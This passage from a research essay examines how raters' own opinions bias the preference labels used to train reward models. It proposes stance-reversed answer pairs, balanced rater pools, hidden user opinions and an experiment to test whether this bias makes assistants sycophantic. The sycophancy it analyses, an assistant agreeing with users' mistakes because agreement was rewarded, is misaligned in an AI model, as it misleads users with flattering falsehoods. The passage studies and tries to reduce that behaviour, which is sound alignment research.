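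Recent research on human annotators has looked at effort rather than this bias. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) study how to assess annotators and motivate them to report their preferences carefully. A golden question is a test item for which the company collecting the ratings already knows the right label. A biased rater can be careful, so she may pass most of these. But the company could write golden questions on contested topics, with the facts favouring each side in half of them. If a rater gets them wrong mainly when the facts are against her side, more effort won't fix the problem.

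Consistency checks have a similar gap, because a committed partisan would pass them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions, rewording them and changing their order to find people who answer without a stable preference. If a developer only removes these inconsistent raters, partisans may make up a larger share of those who remain.

### Matched answers that reach opposite conclusions

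The easiest way to look for the bias is to ask raters whether they agree with each answer. *I understand your perspective* (2026) did this in a study of persuasion. Annotators read an online post and two replies, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5, and said whether they agreed with each. They then chose the reply they thought was more likely to change the poster's mind.

| Which reply the annotator agreed with | Cases | Chose GPT-3.5's reply |
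|---|---|---|
| Only GPT-3.5's | 33 | 31 (94%) |
| Both or neither | 58 | 49 (84%) |
| Only the person's | 9 | 3 (33%) |

Although annotators were supposed to judge what would persuade somebody else, their choices still followed their own opinions. But the last row had only nine cases, and a persuasive reply might have changed the annotators' opinions before they said whether they agreed. To rule out that effect, researchers need to ask annotators for their opinions before they read anything.

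To detect the bias, rating tasks need answers of equal quality. A stance-reversed pair is two answers that are identical except for their opposite conclusions, like Guess and Coppock's summaries of a gun control study. If supporters of gun control prefer one answer and opponents prefer the other, differences in length, style or research methods can't explain the disagreement.

Making such pairs is difficult when the evidence isn't balanced. If most good studies point one way, the reversed answer has to misreport them or rely on invented ones, and a knowledgeable rater should mark it down. Comparing supporters' and opponents' scores helps separate this difference in quality from bias. Suppose supporters score the answer in favour of gun control 0.9 points higher than its counterpart, and opponents score it 0.1 points higher. If both sides are equally biased, the answer is better by the average,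 0.5 points, and bias shifts each side's gap by 0.4 points towards its own view. If they aren't equally biased, these figures aren't enough to separate bias from quality. Raters without an opinion could then give a baseline, but as in the Beirut study, people who call themselves neutral may lean one way.

Detecting bias in a single rater also requires many pairs. Someone who picks her own side's answer 69% of the time would pick it in about 14 of 20 pairs, but an unbiased rater has about a 6% chance of picking it at least 14 times. Twenty pairs per rater are enough to measure bias in a large group, but too few to conclude that a particular rater is biased.

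Raters who see both halves of a pair may realize they are being tested and score them equally to look consistent. Researchers who want to measure the bias could show the halves to the same raters weeks apart, or to different raters with similar opinions. Developers who only want to reduce the bias could show the halves together, so that raters don't have to imagine the reversed answer.

### Who rates, and what they see

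If a reward model has learned a political slant from a one-sided group of raters, a developer can recruit equal numbers from each side. The developer would need to ask raters for their opinions on each issue, because party membership is an imperfect guide. Balancing the group also takes more labels. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 in the formula from the previous section. Unbiased raters would prefer it 62% of the time. An evenly split group with a bias of 0.8 would still prefer it 61% of the time, but with a bias of 3 this falls to 52%, and the developer would need many more labels to notice that one answer is better.

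Having equal numbers of raters on each side doesn't guarantee that their biases cancel out. If supporters of gun control have a bias of 0.8 and opponents have a bias of 1.5, an answer favouring gun control will win only 44% of comparisons against an equally good answer opposing it. Balancing the group also doesn't stop users from rewarding agreement when they rate replies to their own opinions.

Hiding the user's opinion from annotators deals with agreement more directly. If a user writes "I'm sure stricter gun laws save lives, don't they?", the annotator could see only "Do stricter gun laws save lives?", so she can't side with the user out of kindness. The developer can then attach her label to the original message, so the reward model trains on examples in which the user's opinion didn't affect her choice. Mytsyk and colleagues report that Dubois and colleagues (2026) tried something similar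 on models, and that rewording users' assertions as neutral questions reduced sycophancy more than telling a model not to be sycophantic.

Hiding a user's opinion from annotators requires someone to rewrite the user's messages, and an answer that begins "You're right" still reveals that opinion. The annotator's own opinion can also still affect her choice. Requests for personal advice are harder to rewrite, because a user's account of a quarrel contains both her opinion and most of the facts. The method doesn't work at all for a thumbs-up from the user herself, since she already knows her own opinion.

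A developer can also have one group of people check facts and another choose the answers they prefer. Fact-checkers, with sources and enough time, would look at each claim without seeing the whole answer. The other raters would then compare only the answers that passed. This stops one good impression from raising every score and keeps agreeable falsehoods out of the comparison. It is probably the most expensive of these methods, since an answer may contain a dozen claims. It also misses omissions, because each claim in a one-sided answer can be true. Checkers would need to ask what important evidence is missing, and their opinions could affect what they consider important. Answers to questions about values may contain little to check.

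### The missing experiment

None of these methods would show whether naive realism or false consensus causes the bias. An experiment could test that by measuring raters' beliefs, collecting the same raters' judgments of AI answers, and training an assistant on those judgments.

1. A week or more before any rating, researchers would ask people for their opinions on several divisive factual questions, how sure they are, and what share of other people agree with them. They would measure felt objectivity with the bias blind spot scale. The delay matters because Uhlmann and Cohen found that prompting people to think of themselves as objective could change their decisions.
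2. The raters would then score stance-reversed pairs for accuracy, helpfulness and neutrality, and choose the better answer. Half would rate replies to messages stating their own opinions, and half would rate replies to strangers who held various opinions. Some pairs would concern topics like bread-making, to hide the purpose.
3. The researchers would randomly vary the instructions. Some raters would ask themselves about the opposite result, and others would see accurate polls before judging for most users. Comparison groups would get neither.
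4. Using only labels from raters with ordinary instructions, the researchers would train four reward models. They would use raters with high or low felt objectivity, rating replies to their own opinions or to strangers', and match the groups on how strongly they held their views. They would then tune copies of one assistant against each reward model and test them on new topics.

If 2,000 people with ordinary instructions each judged 20 pairs, they would produce 40,000 labels. Each reward model would get 10,000, somewhat fewer than the 15,000 that Sharma and colleagues analysed. At two minutes per pair and $15 an hour, all 40,000 labels would cost about $20,000. Writing fair pairs and recruiting the comparison groups would add to that.

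| Link | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| From opinion to score | Each side scores its own answer higher | Both sides prefer the same answers by the same amount |
| From felt objectivity to score | The gap is larger among people who feel more objective, even when they are equally sure of their views, and asking about the opposite result narrows it | People who doubt their objectivity show an equally large gap |
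| From assumed agreement to score | People who overestimate agreement favour their own side more when judging for most users, and seeing polls reduces this | Polls correct people's estimates but don't change their scores |
| From score to reward | Reward models trained on people's ratings of replies to their own opinions favour agreement on new topics, especially if the raters felt objective | Those reward models favour agreement no more than the ones trained on replies to strangers |
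| From reward to behaviour | The assistant agrees with users' mistakes more often after tuning | Its agreement doesn't increase, even though the reward model favours it |

Comparing how people rate replies to their own opinions with how they rate replies to strangers would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts.

A null result would not rule out bias, because the bias could be too small to detect, or the pairs might concern topics that few of the raters care about. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap they would treat as negligible. If raters instead favour their own side whether or not they feel objective, their labels could still teach an assistant to agree with users. Developers would still have to correct the labels, but they would have little reason to blame naive realism.
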